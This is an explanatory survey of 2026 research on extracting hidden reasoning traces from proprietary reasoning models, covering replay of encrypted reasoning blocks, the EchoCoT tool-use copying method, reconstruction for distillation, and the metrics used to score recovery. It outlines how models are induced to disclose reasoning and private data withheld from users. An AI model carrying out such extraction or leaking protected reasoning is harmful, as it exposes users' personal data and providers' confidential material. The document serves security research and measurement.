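# Leakage of hidden reasoning traces in large reasoning models: how much has been recovered, and how well it has been measured

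## What is a hidden reasoning trace, and what counts as leaking it?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before its answer. Given a hard problem, it restates the question, tries an approach, checks a result and perhaps gives up on a path that fails. This text is the reasoning trace, which many papers call the chain of thought. It can be much longer than the answer. Its length is measured in tokens, the short words or pieces of longer words that a language model produces one at a time. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and in its sample response 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning.

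Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep this text from their users, which makes it a hidden trace. By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model and read its traces. During 2026 several research groups reported recovering hidden traces from outside, some nearly word for word. The phrase "extracted reasoning" covers all of these results, but what the groups recovered differs a good deal from study to study.

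### What the user receives instead

Withholding the full reasoning is fairly recent. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned it, while the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which also serves Claude. Anthropic's current guide, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw text.

The user always gets the answer, and some providers add a reasoning summary, which is a short account of the trace. At Anthropic, a second model writes the summary, and on many recent Claude models the summary field is empty unless the developer asks for it. A summary leaves out most of the trace's text. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, found that summaries from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had a median length of about 592 tokens and that the traces were typically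 about four times as long.

Providers also report a token count, the number of reasoning tokens the model used, for billing. Customers pay for every hidden token, including those a summary leaves out, so an outsider can estimate the length of the hidden text from the count.

Some interfaces also return an encrypted reasoning block, a long unreadable string that contains the full trace. In *RECAST*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) queried Claude Sonnet 5.5 through a standard chat interface and received an answer and usage figures, but no summary or encrypted block.

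### Why providers hide the trace and still hand it back

The commercial reason is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or reasoning of another. A trace contains the steps as well as the result, so a student model usually learns much more from it than from the answer alone. Zhang and colleagues recount that in February 2026 Anthropic accused several competing laboratories of large distillation campaigns against its reasoning models. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (Lu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) also cites reports of such attempts from Google and OpenAI.

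The other reasons concern what a trace may contain. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can work through dangerous detail in its reasoning and then decline the request in its answer. A trace can also repeat a user's personal data or confidential instructions a business gave the model.

The providers' own explanations are less detailed. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says only summaries are shown "for safety". Anthropic writes that summaries prevent misuse. An earlier Anthropic guide, *extended thinking*, gave developers a sentence to show their users, which said that some reasoning was encrypted for "safety reasons". None of these explanations mentions distillation, so researchers have partly inferred the commercial motive. The inference is reasonable, since Anthropic's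 recent models have a refusal category named "reasoning_extraction".

A provider can't simply delete each trace for secrecy once the model has used it, because the model often needs that reasoning again before the task is over. Suppose a model planning a journey reasons that it needs the train times, sends a request to a timetable service (a tool call) and stops. When the times arrive, the model has no memory beyond the text it now receives, so without its earlier reasoning it would have to start over. OpenAI therefore urges developers to send back all reasoning since the user's last message, and Anthropic requires them to return the reasoning blocks complete and unaltered.

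There is less need to keep the reasoning once the model has given its final answer. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, which covers the company's open-weight model, describes the usual convention of keeping the reasoning while a tool call is pending and dropping it after the final answer. But Panfilov and colleagues list several 2026 models that also keep reasoning from earlier turns, including Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 series.

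Storing the trace on the provider's servers between requests costs money, and some customers have contracts under which the provider retains nothing. So the provider sends the trace to the customer's software in an encrypted block, and the software returns the block with the next request. Encryption stops the customer from reading the trace, and an authentication check stops the customer from altering it. The model must still be able to read the trace, which is why Panfilov and colleagues, in an online account of their work, describe encrypted reasoning as only ever "semi-hidden".

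### Three kinds of extracted text

An invented example helps here. Pens come in packs of six and packs of ten, and a user asks for the smallest number of packs that makes exactly 52 pens. The model answers "six packs: four tens and two sixes". Its hidden trace reads:

> 54 pens, so five tens and, no, 52. Five tens is 50, two left, no good. Four tens, 40, twelve left, two sixes. Six packs. One ten and seven sixes also works but that's eight.

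A **replayed trace** is a copy of this text, taken from the model's context or from a stored block. A good copy contains all of it, including the misread 54 and the failed attempt with five tens.

A **re-elicited trace** is reasoning that the same model writes afresh, in a place where the user can see it. It might read:

> 6a + 10b = 52, so 6a ends in 2 and a is 2 or 7. If a = 2, then b = 4, which makes six packs. If a = 7, then b = 1, which makes eight packs. The fewest packs possible is six.

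This is real working by the real model, and it solves the problem. It is also a different text, by a different route.

A **reconstructed trace** is one that somebody composes afterwards, usually with another model, from the question, the answer and sometimes the summary:

> To keep the number of packs small, use as many tens as possible. Four tens make 40 and leave 12, which is two sixes. That gives six packs.

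All three are fluent and all three arrive at six. Now suppose the provider had erased the hidden trace the moment the model finished its answer. Nobody could have made the first text. The second and third could have come out exactly as they did. That is why only a replay is a leak of an existing trace. (A reconstruction from a summary does carry some information from the trace, but the provider released that information itself.)

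The other two kinds can still harm a provider, because a plausible trace may train a student model well even if it isn't authentic. Zhang and colleagues, who reconstruct traces, say their purpose is to support training, whether or not the traces match the target model's true reasoning. Wang and colleagues, who also reconstruct traces, write that they neither need nor claim exact recovery. Both kinds are evidence about what outsiders can imitate, but they don't show whether outsiders can access the hidden trace itself.

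A study's title does not reliably show which kind of text the study contains. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe extracting hidden chain-of-thought, but they collected their text with the models' native reasoning switched off, or at its lowest setting for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, where it cannot be switched off. With native reasoning off, there is no hidden trace to copy. Their text is re-elicited, and they treat it as a proxy for the native trace, which is the trace a model produces in ordinary use, when no one is trying to extract it.

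In a replay, the attempt to extract a trace can change it. Lu and colleagues handle this most carefully, by separating the trace a model writes under an ordinary request, the internal trace it writes under the extraction request, and the text the user then sees. The visible text could closely match the trace written under the extraction request but barely match the ordinary one. (Their own method re-elicits reasoning by showing the model examples in which reasoning is part of the visible reply.) The same distinction matters for *EchoCoT* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which induces a model to copy out reasoning that is still in its context during tool use. The model wrote that reasoning under a request that already included the researchers' tool. Qu, Yang and colleagues argue that the core of the reasoning survives, since the final answers mostly agree with those the model gives otherwise.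 That is suggestive, but different reasoning can reach the same answer, as the two routes to six packs did. By contrast, Panfilov and colleagues replayed blocks saved from ordinary sessions, which contain the native trace.

In this field, ground truth means the actual hidden text, not the computation that produced the answer. A model's written reasoning can omit things that influenced the answer, so even a perfect copy of it may not show everything that led to the answer. Lu and colleagues make the same reservation about the internal traces they record.

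### Private data inside a trace

"Leakage" has an older and quite different meaning in this literature. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) asked how much private user data ends up in reasoning traces when a model acts as a personal assistant. Most of the models they tested were open, so the traces were already available to read.

Their main test used 20 synthetic user profiles with 26 fields each, such as age and health conditions, across eight situations such as booking a restaurant table. The researchers told the models to keep personal details out of their reasoning and write placeholders instead. For six of the eight reasoning models, fewer than 1% of traces contained a placeholder. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate, at about 5%. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of traces contained real values from the profile.

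Raising the reasoning budget of three models from 175 to 1,050 tokens increased the privacy score of their answers by about 10 percentage points on average, but it also increased the share of traces containing private data by about 12. Reasoning also sometimes appeared in the visible answer. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 declined to give a user's age, then resumed reasoning in the answer and stated it.

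*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) extends the result from users' own data to records about third parties. Across the four model families with a thinking mode, 3% to 49% of complete replies contained protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3 8B reduced the share of replies with a leak in the answer from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies then had a leak in the reasoning, the answer or both.

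Leaking a trace is therefore a separate problem from having private data in it, since a leaked trace can consist of harmless algebra and a trace full of private data can stay with the provider. The two problems compound when a leaked trace contains personal data, as happened when Panfilov and colleagues recovered passwords and personal details from encrypted blocks that developers had published in their session logs without being able to read them.

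### From a weekend project to a series of studies

Matthew Green, a cryptographer (not the Green of *Leaky Thoughts*), made the observation behind the replay of encrypted blocks and described it in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a blog post of 29 May. He got an error message about a signature on a block of reasoning while setting up a software agent, and spent a weekend finding out what the blocks were.

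Changing any part of the protected text produced an error, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's services both accepted unaltered blocks from other sessions and other accounts. OpenAI's also accepted a block from one model when it was used with another. Green inferred that each provider was probably protecting every customer's reasoning with a single key.

Green pointed out that a server's acceptance of a replayed block proves little, because the model might ignore the block after the server decrypts it. Replaying a block usually had no visible effect. But in one demonstration a session reasoned about a social security number, and when Green replayed the block in a new session on another account, the same number appeared in the output unprompted. This shows that a model can read a replayed block, but it falls well short of recovering a trace, and Green's attempts to make models disclose what they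 had been told to withhold mostly failed. He also found that the amount of reasoning, or even just the response time, could reveal a secret that the model kept out of its answer. This leak comes through the trace's length and doesn't require access to its text.

Green reported both findings. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce them, and he sent his scripts too late. Anthropic saw no security implications and said it might add a warning for application developers to its documentation. Green said that decision was more or less fine, but still advised both companies to tie each block to its session and account. Panfilov and colleagues later wrote that providers had at first acknowledged no security implications, which fits Anthropic's reply better than OpenAI's. On 11 August, Green added a note to *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* saying that the post had inspired researchers to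 develop a working attack.

Panfilov and colleagues carried out that attack by having another model from the same provider write out a block's contents. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) then used their procedure to collect traces for an entire set of training questions. Other groups used methods that needed no encrypted block, and one had published before Green's post. The studies also differ in whether anyone could compare the extracted text with a true trace.

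| 2026 | Study | Kind of text | True trace available for comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Zhang and colleagues | Reconstructed from question, answer and optional summary | For DeepSeek-R1; not for GPT-5.4 mini |
| June | Lu and colleagues | Re-elicited by example | Yes; open-weight models only |
| August | Panfilov and colleagues | Replayed from encrypted blocks | No; reported token counts instead |
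| August | Qu and colleagues | Replayed from context during tool use | For three open models; not for five proprietary ones |
| September | Luo and colleagues | Re-elicited with native reasoning off or at its lowest | For two open models; not for four proprietary ones |
| September | *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* | Replayed from encrypted blocks | No; reported token counts instead |
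| October | Wang and colleagues | Reconstructed from question and answer | No |

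## How is recovery of a trace scored?

Scoring recovery exactly requires comparing the extracted trace with the true one, and only some of the studies had both. Qu and colleagues write that no criterion for a successful extraction is widely accepted, so they report several measures, covering length, wording and meaning.

The examples in this section use a hidden trace of 100 tokens and three invented attempts to recover it. The *copy* has 95 tokens, of which 90 match the trace in exact spans and five are wrong. The *paraphrase* has 100 tokens and gives the same reasoning in other words. Of its tokens, 80 also occur in the trace, 45 of them in the same order but only 20 in unbroken runs. The *padded copy* contains the whole trace plus 100 tokens of commentary not found in the trace. In the formulas, t is the number of tokens in the hidden trace and e is the number in the extracted text.

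### Length and wording

Length Error is the relative difference between the two lengths:

> Length Error = |e / t − 1|

The copy has a Length Error of 0.05, the paraphrase 0 and the padded copy 1. Length Error doesn't measure content, so a hundred tokens of nonsense would also score 0. An empty text scores 1, but there is no upper limit for a text that is too long, so a few very long outputs can distort an average even if most attempts are close to the right length.

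Both lengths should be counted with the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Qu and colleagues used one public tokenizer for both texts when they tested open models. For proprietary models, they had to compare their own count with the provider's reported token count, which comes from a different tokenizer, so even a perfect copy might not score exactly 0. Panfilov and colleagues, who use the plain ratio e / t, avoided this mismatch by submitting each extracted text to the source model as ordinary input and using the token count the provider reported for it.

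Token F1 measures shared vocabulary. Qu and colleagues take it from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. If c is the number of tokens the two texts have in common, counting repeats, then c / e is the precision (how much of the extracted text belongs to the trace) and c / t is the recall (how much of the trace the extracted text contains). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to:

> Token F1 = 2c / (e + t)

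The copy scores 180/195, or 0.92. The paraphrase scores 0.80, which is high for a text that copies so little, because Token F1 does not depend on word order. In the pens example, "four tens and two sixes" and "two tens and four sixes" have a Token F1 of 1, although one makes 52 pens and the other 44. Texts about the same problem also share numbers, names and technical terms even when nothing was copied. Zhang and colleagues report a token-overlap F1 of 52.76 out of 100 between their reconstructed traces and the true traces of DeepSeek-R1.

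ROUGE-L, a measure from research on automatic summaries, brings order back in. It uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has k tokens, the usual balanced form is:

> ROUGE-L = 2k / (e + t)

The copy still scores 0.92, but the paraphrase drops to 0.45. The two phrases about pens share only "tens and sixes" in the same order, so their score falls from 1 to 0.6.

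Token-EM (EM stands for exact match) is the share of the true trace that reappears in exactly matching spans. Between the spans, tokens may be missing or extra. If the matching spans contain m tokens in total:

> Token-EM = m / t

The copy scores 0.90 and the paraphrase 0.20. Qu and colleagues call this the strictest of their measures of wording, which is true for a paraphrase. But it is the most lenient for the padded copy, because the only length in the fraction is that of the true trace, so the 100 tokens of commentary don't lower the score from 1. Something similar probably explains why Token-EM is higher than ROUGE-L in one of their averages (0.823 versus 0.815).

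Their definition also sets no minimum length for a span. If a single matching token counts as a span, the invented paraphrase could score as much as 0.45 instead of 0.20.

All of these measures weight every token equally. The hidden trace in the pens example opens with a misread "54". If an extracted text had the correct "52" instead, it would lose credit for only one token, the same as for a changed comma, even though such a misreading helps distinguish a real trace from a tidy explanation.

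### One pass mark for length and wording

Since Token-EM takes no account of added text, Qu and colleagues combine it with a limit on length. An attempt succeeds at level x only if it meets both conditions, and ASR@x, the attack success rate, is the share of attempts that do:

> ASR@x = (attempts with Token-EM ≥ x/100 and Length Error ≤ 1 − x/100) / (all attempts)

At level 90, a text needs a Token-EM of at least 0.90 and a Length Error of at most 0.10. The copy meets both conditions. It fails at level 95 because its Token-EM is too low, though its Length Error is just within the limit of 0.05. The padded copy is too long to pass at any level.

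The length limit still allows some text from outside the trace. An extraction of 110 tokens passes at level 90 if 90 of them match, so the other 20, nearly a fifth of the extraction, can come from elsewhere. At level 99, the same calculation allows two such tokens.

### Substitutes for the true trace

Researchers can't see a proprietary model's trace tokens, only the reported token count and sometimes a reasoning summary. They can still compute Length Error from the count. To score content, Qu and colleagues use the summary in two ways.

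The simpler measure looks for the summary's words in the extracted text:

> Summary Token Recall = (summary tokens that also occur in the extracted text) / (all summary tokens)

The score is recall because precision would penalize a faithful copy for containing details the summary omits. But a perfect copy can still score below 1, because a second model may have written the summary in words that the trace doesn't use. A long, rambling text can also contain the summary's words by chance, which raises its recall.

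The Entailment Score compares meaning. Qu and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5-Nano, split each summary into atomic claims (single statements that are true or false on their own) and decide which of them the extracted text supports:

> Entailment Score = (summary claims that the extracted text supports) / (all summary claims)

Suppose the summary of the 100-token trace has 20 tokens and makes four claims, and all three example texts contain 16 of those tokens and support all four claims. Each text then has a Summary Token Recall of 0.80 and an Entailment Score of 1. A paraphrase that keeps the main points can therefore score as high as a copy. The Entailment Score also does not check anything outside the summary, so an extracted text could score 1 even if its middle section were made up.

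| Measure | Copy (95 tokens) | Paraphrase (100 tokens) | Padded copy (200 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length Error (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Token F1 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Token-EM | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Success at level 90 | Yes | No | No |
| Success at level 95 | No | No | No |
| Summary Token Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Entailment Score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

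Measures of meaning suit re-elicited traces better than exact matching does, because these traces will differ in wording from the internal trace even when the reasoning is the same. Lu and colleagues study such traces using lexical overlap, an entailment metric, a general rating by a language model, and Step F1. Step F1 splits both traces into individual reasoning steps and matches the equivalent ones. Unlike the Entailment Score, it also penalizes steps that appear only in the extracted text. GPT-5 mini both identifies the steps and judges whether they match, so the score depends on its judgement as well as on the traces. A high Step F1 is good evidence of similar reasoning, but a paraphrase can also score highly.

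### Where the 90% threshold comes from

Qu and colleagues write that earlier studies often treat an exact-match score above 0.90 as near-verbatim. The two studies they cite are about memorised training data, which is text that a model was trained on and can later repeat.

In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave models 50 tokens from a document and compared the next 50 with the real continuation. They accepted up to five edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. Five edits in 50 tokens is 10%, which is presumably where the figure of 0.90 comes from. They also report results for every tolerance from zero to five edits. For one open model, OLMo 2 32B, the share of Wikipedia passages they could extract rose from 1.42% with no edits to 2.57% with up to five. Some of the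 edits are trivial, such as a space after a dash.

The other study, *Retracing the Past* (Ko, Billa and colleagues, 2025), looked for 50-token matches with training data, allowing zero, five or ten mismatches. It calls both looser settings near-verbatim, and ten mismatches in 50 tokens is only 80% agreement. So neither study sets a cutoff at 0.90.

Google's reports on its Gemma models, *Gemma* (2024) and *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), count a passage as approximately memorised if its edit distance from the source is at most 10%. For the idea of approximate memorisation, *Gemma* cites *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), which instead required a score of 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap in runs of one to four words. The researchers chose a high threshold to get a reliable lower bound. In the examples they read, every passage above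 the threshold was plainly memorised, and so were some below it.

A threshold for 50 tokens doesn't carry over neatly to a long trace. Ten percent of a 50-token passage is five tokens, but ten percent of a 20,000-token trace is 2,000, enough to hold an entire abandoned approach. The same problem arises when extracting whole books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) argues that the usual criteria for short passages don't apply to long outputs. Its procedure finds matching blocks of words, joins blocks separated by only a few words, and discards those still too short, since brief matches can be coincidence. In the final pass, a block needs at least 100 matching words. Near-verbatim recall is the share of the book inside the remaining blocks, a measure similar to Token-EM with a minimum span length. The procedure also reports missing and additional words separately. For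 the invented copy, the same counts would be ten tokens missing and five added, which is more informative than a pass at level 90.

Researchers who study memorisation can also check whether a threshold is too low by testing the model on text it could not have memorised. Cooper and colleagues ran their procedure on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from after the model's training cutoff, and the extraction rate stayed near zero. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes using the model's scores on such unseen text to set the threshold.

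For hidden traces, a natural control is another trace that the same model wrote for the same question. Lu and colleagues run each question several times and compare each exposed trace with the internal trace from its own run and with those from the other runs. If the exposed trace is no closer to the internal trace from its own run than to the others, the similarity comes from the question and the model's habits, and the extraction has recovered nothing specific to that run.

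Qu and colleagues did not calibrate their 90% level in this way, but their tests include a rough check. They scored reconstructed traces by the same rules, and none passed at that level on any of the three open models, so a plausible paraphrase seems very unlikely to pass by chance. The exact level is still a convention, and changing it changes the reported success rate. This is a good reason to publish results at several levels, as they do.

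### Which attempts count

A success rate also depends on which attempts the denominator includes. If researchers try 100 questions, get no text for ten of them, and recover 45 traces that pass, the success rate is 45% of all attempts or 50% of the attempts that produced text. Qu and colleagues include all attempts in the denominator for ASR@x and count an attempt as a failure if the model never called the tool their method relies on. Ko and colleagues likewise report matches as a share of all 500 generated responses.

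Some of the results on proprietary models are averages over only some of the attempts. Qu and colleagues calculate their length percentages over all 400 questions per model, but they average the Entailment Score and Summary Token Recall only over texts that have a usable summary and a Length Error of at most 0.3. That leaves between 95 and 312 of the 400, depending on the model. Because these averages leave out attempts that were far off in length, readers who apply them to all attempts will overestimate the method.

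The number of tries per question matters just as much. In one example from Cooper and colleagues, a model produces an exact copy of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* about once in seven tries. With ten tries, the chance of at least one exact copy is about 79%. A definition of memorisation that the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) credits to Hayes and colleagues therefore counts a text as extractable if it appears in at least one of n completions with at least a stated probability p. Work on hidden traces has no equivalent yet. Panfilov and colleagues took the best of several samples when they extracted traces from OpenAI's models, so we can't tell from the close match in length how often a single attempt works.

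A study that scores only the best of several candidates needs a rule for choosing it. Qu and colleagues get up to three candidates per question and score the one with the smallest Length Error. An outsider could apply this rule because it requires only the length of the hidden trace. Choosing the candidate with the highest Token-EM would require the true text, so the result would overstate what an outsider can achieve.

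But selecting one of three candidates by length makes Length Error look better. If each candidate independently had a one-in-five chance of landing within 10% of the right length, at least one would do so 49% of the time. Token-EM provides a separate check on the chosen text for open models, but for proprietary models one of the main scores is Length Error, even though length was already used to choose the text.

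## How much is recovered when the true trace can be checked?

The best evidence comes from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-Plus and GLM-5.2, three models whose reasoning anyone can read. Qu and colleagues used EchoCoT to try to extract these models' traces during tool use, as if the traces were hidden, and then compared the results with the true traces. To extract each trace, they used only its length and a summary of it, both of which a provider might reveal. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the summaries to imitate those that commercial providers show, at about a fifth to a quarter of the length of the trace.

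For each model, an automatic search tuned the wording of EchoCoT's requests on 540 questions from OpenThoughts, a collection covering mathematics, science, coding and riddles. The researchers then fixed the wording and tested it on 360 other OpenThoughts questions, and on 100 questions from each of three collections that the search had not used: MATH500 (competition mathematics), JEEBench (problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam) and LiveCodeBench (programming). They ran each question once.

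### Success rates

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.5-Plus | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenThoughts (360 questions)** | | | |
| Success at level 99 | 46.1% | 22.8% | 31.1% |
| Success at level 95 | 61.9% | 27.5% | 39.4% |
| Success at level 90 | 66.4% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| Mean Token-EM | 0.823 | 0.495 | 0.649 |
| Mean ROUGE-L | 0.815 | 0.523 | 0.661 |
| **Unseen collections (100 questions each), level 90** | | | |
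| MATH500 | 80% | 19% | 50% |
| JEEBench | 71% | 12% | 50% |
| LiveCodeBench | 64% | 37% | 40% |

Level 90 allows a 10% shortfall in matching tokens and a 10% error in length. At that level, two thirds of the attempts on DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed, along with about two fifths of those on GLM-5.2 and just under a third of those on Qwen3.5-Plus.

Most of the texts that passed at level 90 had very little missing. About seven in ten of the DeepSeek texts in this group also passed at level 99, and the share was nearly three quarters for the other two models.

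In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 21,106 tokens of reasoning to solve a complex physics question, and the extracted text had 21,109 tokens. Only three of its 1,132 lines differed from the original, and their content was the same because the model had only replaced LaTeX notation with Unicode symbols.

The tuned wording also worked on the unseen collections, where success at level 90 ranged from 12% for Qwen3.5-Plus on JEEBench to 80% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on MATH500. DeepSeek did better on two of the unseen collections than on OpenThoughts, so the wording was clearly not specific to OpenThoughts questions. Within OpenThoughts, DeepSeek's success rate was at least 55% on each of the collection's nine sources. Qwen's results transferred less evenly, falling from 30.8% on OpenThoughts to 12% on JEEBench and 19% on MATH500 but rising to 37% on LiveCodeBench.

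Qu and colleagues ran three other methods for comparison. When they asked a model to repeat its reasoning after it had answered, no text passed at any level. This is probably because models usually drop their reasoning from the context after the final answer, which would have left nothing to copy. The reconstruction method of Zhang and colleagues also scored zero throughout, as expected for a method that doesn't aim at an exact copy. The example-based method of Lu and colleagues passed at level 90 on between 0.3% and 1.9% of the OpenThoughts questions, depending on the model, and on at most 5% of any unseen collection.

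### Copied or written afresh?

If a model tends to write nearly the same trace each time it is given the same question, a high match could occur without the original trace leaking. The extraction may have prompted the model to solve the question again.

Luo and colleagues provide a way to judge this. They collected ten native traces per question from two of the same models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2, on 80 competition mathematics problems, and compared pairs of traces that a model had written independently for the same question. Of all the different five-word sequences in such a pair, fewer than 2% occurred in both traces. The average ROUGE-L was about 0.20 for each model, compared with 0.815 and 0.661 for the texts that EchoCoT extracted from them. The gap is very wide, although the figures are only roughly comparable because the two studies used different questions.

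The comparison methods, the plain request and the reconstruction method, produced texts with an average ROUGE-L of 0.16 to 0.22, depending on the model. That is about what a second, independent trace would score, so there is no sign that either method recovered wording specific to the hidden trace.

In the most important control, Qu and colleagues directly tested whether the models were copying their traces. For 100 OpenThoughts test questions, they deleted the trace from the model's context partway through the extraction and left the visible conversation in place. Success at level 90 averaged 46% with the trace present (66% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 24% for Qwen3.5-Plus and 48% for GLM-5.2) and was 0% for all three models when it was deleted.

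In the control, the trace was deleted after the first tool call, so the model had one chance to write out its reasoning while the trace was still there. But in the ordinary runs, every text that passed at level 90 came from a later call, and in the control those later calls took place without the trace.

A hundred questions per model is enough to rule out a success rate of 24% or 66% without the trace. If the true rate without it were 3%, all 100 attempts would still fail about one time in twenty, so a rare lucky match remains possible.

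The model in the control still had the question, its own abilities and the visible conversation, including whatever it had written at the first call, but it did not produce a near-verbatim text. Together with the close match in wording, this is strong evidence that the successful extractions are copies of an existing trace, and therefore replayed traces in the strict sense.

The control doesn't show whether an unsuccessful text half as long as the trace is a partial copy, a condensed version or a new explanation. The control also doesn't show that the copied trace matches the native one. The final answers agreed with those from an ordinary run in 88% to 92% of cases. Some of the disagreement is probably chance, because the researchers ran the models at temperature 1.0, a setting at which the output varies from run to run.

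### Very long traces

Qu and colleagues also broke down the DeepSeek-V4-Flash results by the length of the true trace, using all 660 questions from the four collections. Success at level 90 was between 59% and 86% for traces shorter than 16,000 tokens and fell to 32% for longer ones. Some traces of more than 20,000 tokens were still recovered nearly intact, as in the physics example.

Part of the fall may come from a general weakness in copying. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked leading models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, to reproduce strings exactly. The models often failed, and more often as the strings got longer. The researchers think a model finds its place in the original by looking for a stretch that resembles what it has just written. If the same stretch occurs twice, the model can continue from the wrong one.

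Reasoning traces offer many chances for that mistake, since a model may restate the same equation many times while it tries different approaches. But Wen and colleagues deliberately made their strings repetitive, and copying got worse as they added repetition. Their strings of only two different symbols, such as 0 and 1, were at most about 4,000 symbols long, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash copied 21,000 tokens of physics almost perfectly. A trace is evidently much easier to copy than these deliberately repetitive strings.

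*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, that small errors accumulate until a flawless transcription is rare. This could explain why a long copy misses level 99, but it's a poor explanation for missing level 90, because a copy with small errors can still reach that level at any length. If a model gets one token in a hundred wrong, about 99% of the tokens still match, whether the trace has 1,000 tokens or 20,000. A copy misses level 90 only if it omits, adds or rewrites a substantial amount of text.

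There are other possible causes. The researchers limited output to 32,768 tokens, which may have cut off some attempts on the longest traces. Long traces also tend to come from harder questions, so the breakdown doesn't isolate the effect of length.

### How the other attempts failed

Qu and colleagues sorted the attempts that missed level 90 into four groups. The table below converts their figures into shares of all 660 attempts per model, so that readers can compare the failures with the successes.

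| Outcome at level 90 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.5-Plus | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 68.8% | 27.1% | 44.1% |
| Too short | 14.2% | 46.7% | 34.7% |
| Too long | 8.2% | 14.7% | 12.1% |
| About the right length, but rewritten | 2.4% | 7.7% | 4.1% |
| Model never called the tool | 6.4% | 3.8% | 5.0% |

In every model's failed attempts, the text was most often too short (46% to 64% of failures). In another 20% to 26% it was too long, and in only 7% to 11% it was about the right length but worded differently.

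The researchers looked through the short texts and found no refusals. The models had complied but left out much of the reasoning. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* suggests a plausible reason: training rewards models for being helpful and concise, which may push them to summarise long material even when the task is to copy it.

On these three models, an extracted text of about the right length was usually a close copy of the true trace, which matters for interpreting results where that trace is unavailable. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 454 attempts passed and 16 had about the right length but failed on wording, so about 97% of the texts of about the right length were near-verbatim. The share was about 92% for GLM-5.2 and 78% for Qwen3.5-Plus. These percentages may not hold for other methods or models, since a reconstruction can have the right length without containing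 any copied text.

Many of the failed attempts also leaked part of the trace, so they can't be assumed harmless. The researchers don't report Token-EM separately for failures, but the overall averages on OpenThoughts set a minimum. Even if every successful DeepSeek text had a perfect Token-EM of 1, the failed texts must have averaged at least 0.37, because the overall average was 0.823. The same calculation gives at least 0.36 for GLM-5.2 and 0.27 for Qwen3.5-Plus. By comparison, reconstructed traces, which show how much matches without any copying, averaged between 0.09 and 0.16.

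Texts that are too long can contain the whole trace. They also distort the average Length Error, which was 1.04 for GLM-5.2 on OpenThoughts even though more than 40% of its texts were within 10% of the right length. The success rates better show what the method usually achieves.

### Why the three models differ

Most of the gap between the models comes from texts that are too short. Over the 660 questions, Qwen3.5-Plus had 275 more failures than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 214 of them due to short texts, and GLM-5.2 had 163 more, 135 of them due to short texts. The main question is therefore why Qwen and GLM leave out more of their reasoning when they write it down again.

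An inability to copy seems unlikely to explain Qwen's result. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured how much of a model's reasoning repeats its prompt and found that Qwen3.5-Plus copied heavily. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, 41.5% of the three-word sequences in its reasoning also occurred in the prompt, rising to 70.8% with prompts of 64,000 tokens. Repeating short phrases while working on a problem is easier than transcribing a whole trace, so this doesn't prove that Qwen could have produced full copies, but it makes a general reluctance to copy less plausible.

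The wording of the requests had a large effect. With hand-written requests, the success rate at level 90 on OpenThoughts was 36.1% for DeepSeek, 20.8% for GLM and 1.7% for Qwen. One version of the automatic search, which scored the extracted texts by length alone, raised DeepSeek to 50.6% and Qwen to 6.1% but lowered GLM to 16.4%. The version that also used the summaries produced the main results, including Qwen's 30.8%.

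A model's success rate therefore depends partly on how well the search suited it. If the researchers had stopped after the first version, Qwen would have looked almost immune. A better search might raise its rate again, so 30.8% is best read as a minimum for what outsiders could recover from Qwen. The ranking of the three models could also change with different wording.

The type of question also affects the success rate, but not in the same way for every model. Among the unseen collections, programming gave Qwen its highest success rate and DeepSeek and GLM their lowest. A general difference in copying ability between the models wouldn't produce that pattern. Trace length might contribute, since harder questions lead some models to write much more than others, but the published breakdown by length covers only DeepSeek.

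These results provide little evidence about how a model would behave if its developer had trained it to keep its reasoning private. These developers let users read the traces, so they had little reason to train their models to hide them. Qu and colleagues found that proprietary models were more resistant, and had to strengthen their method for those models.

### What a single run leaves unknown

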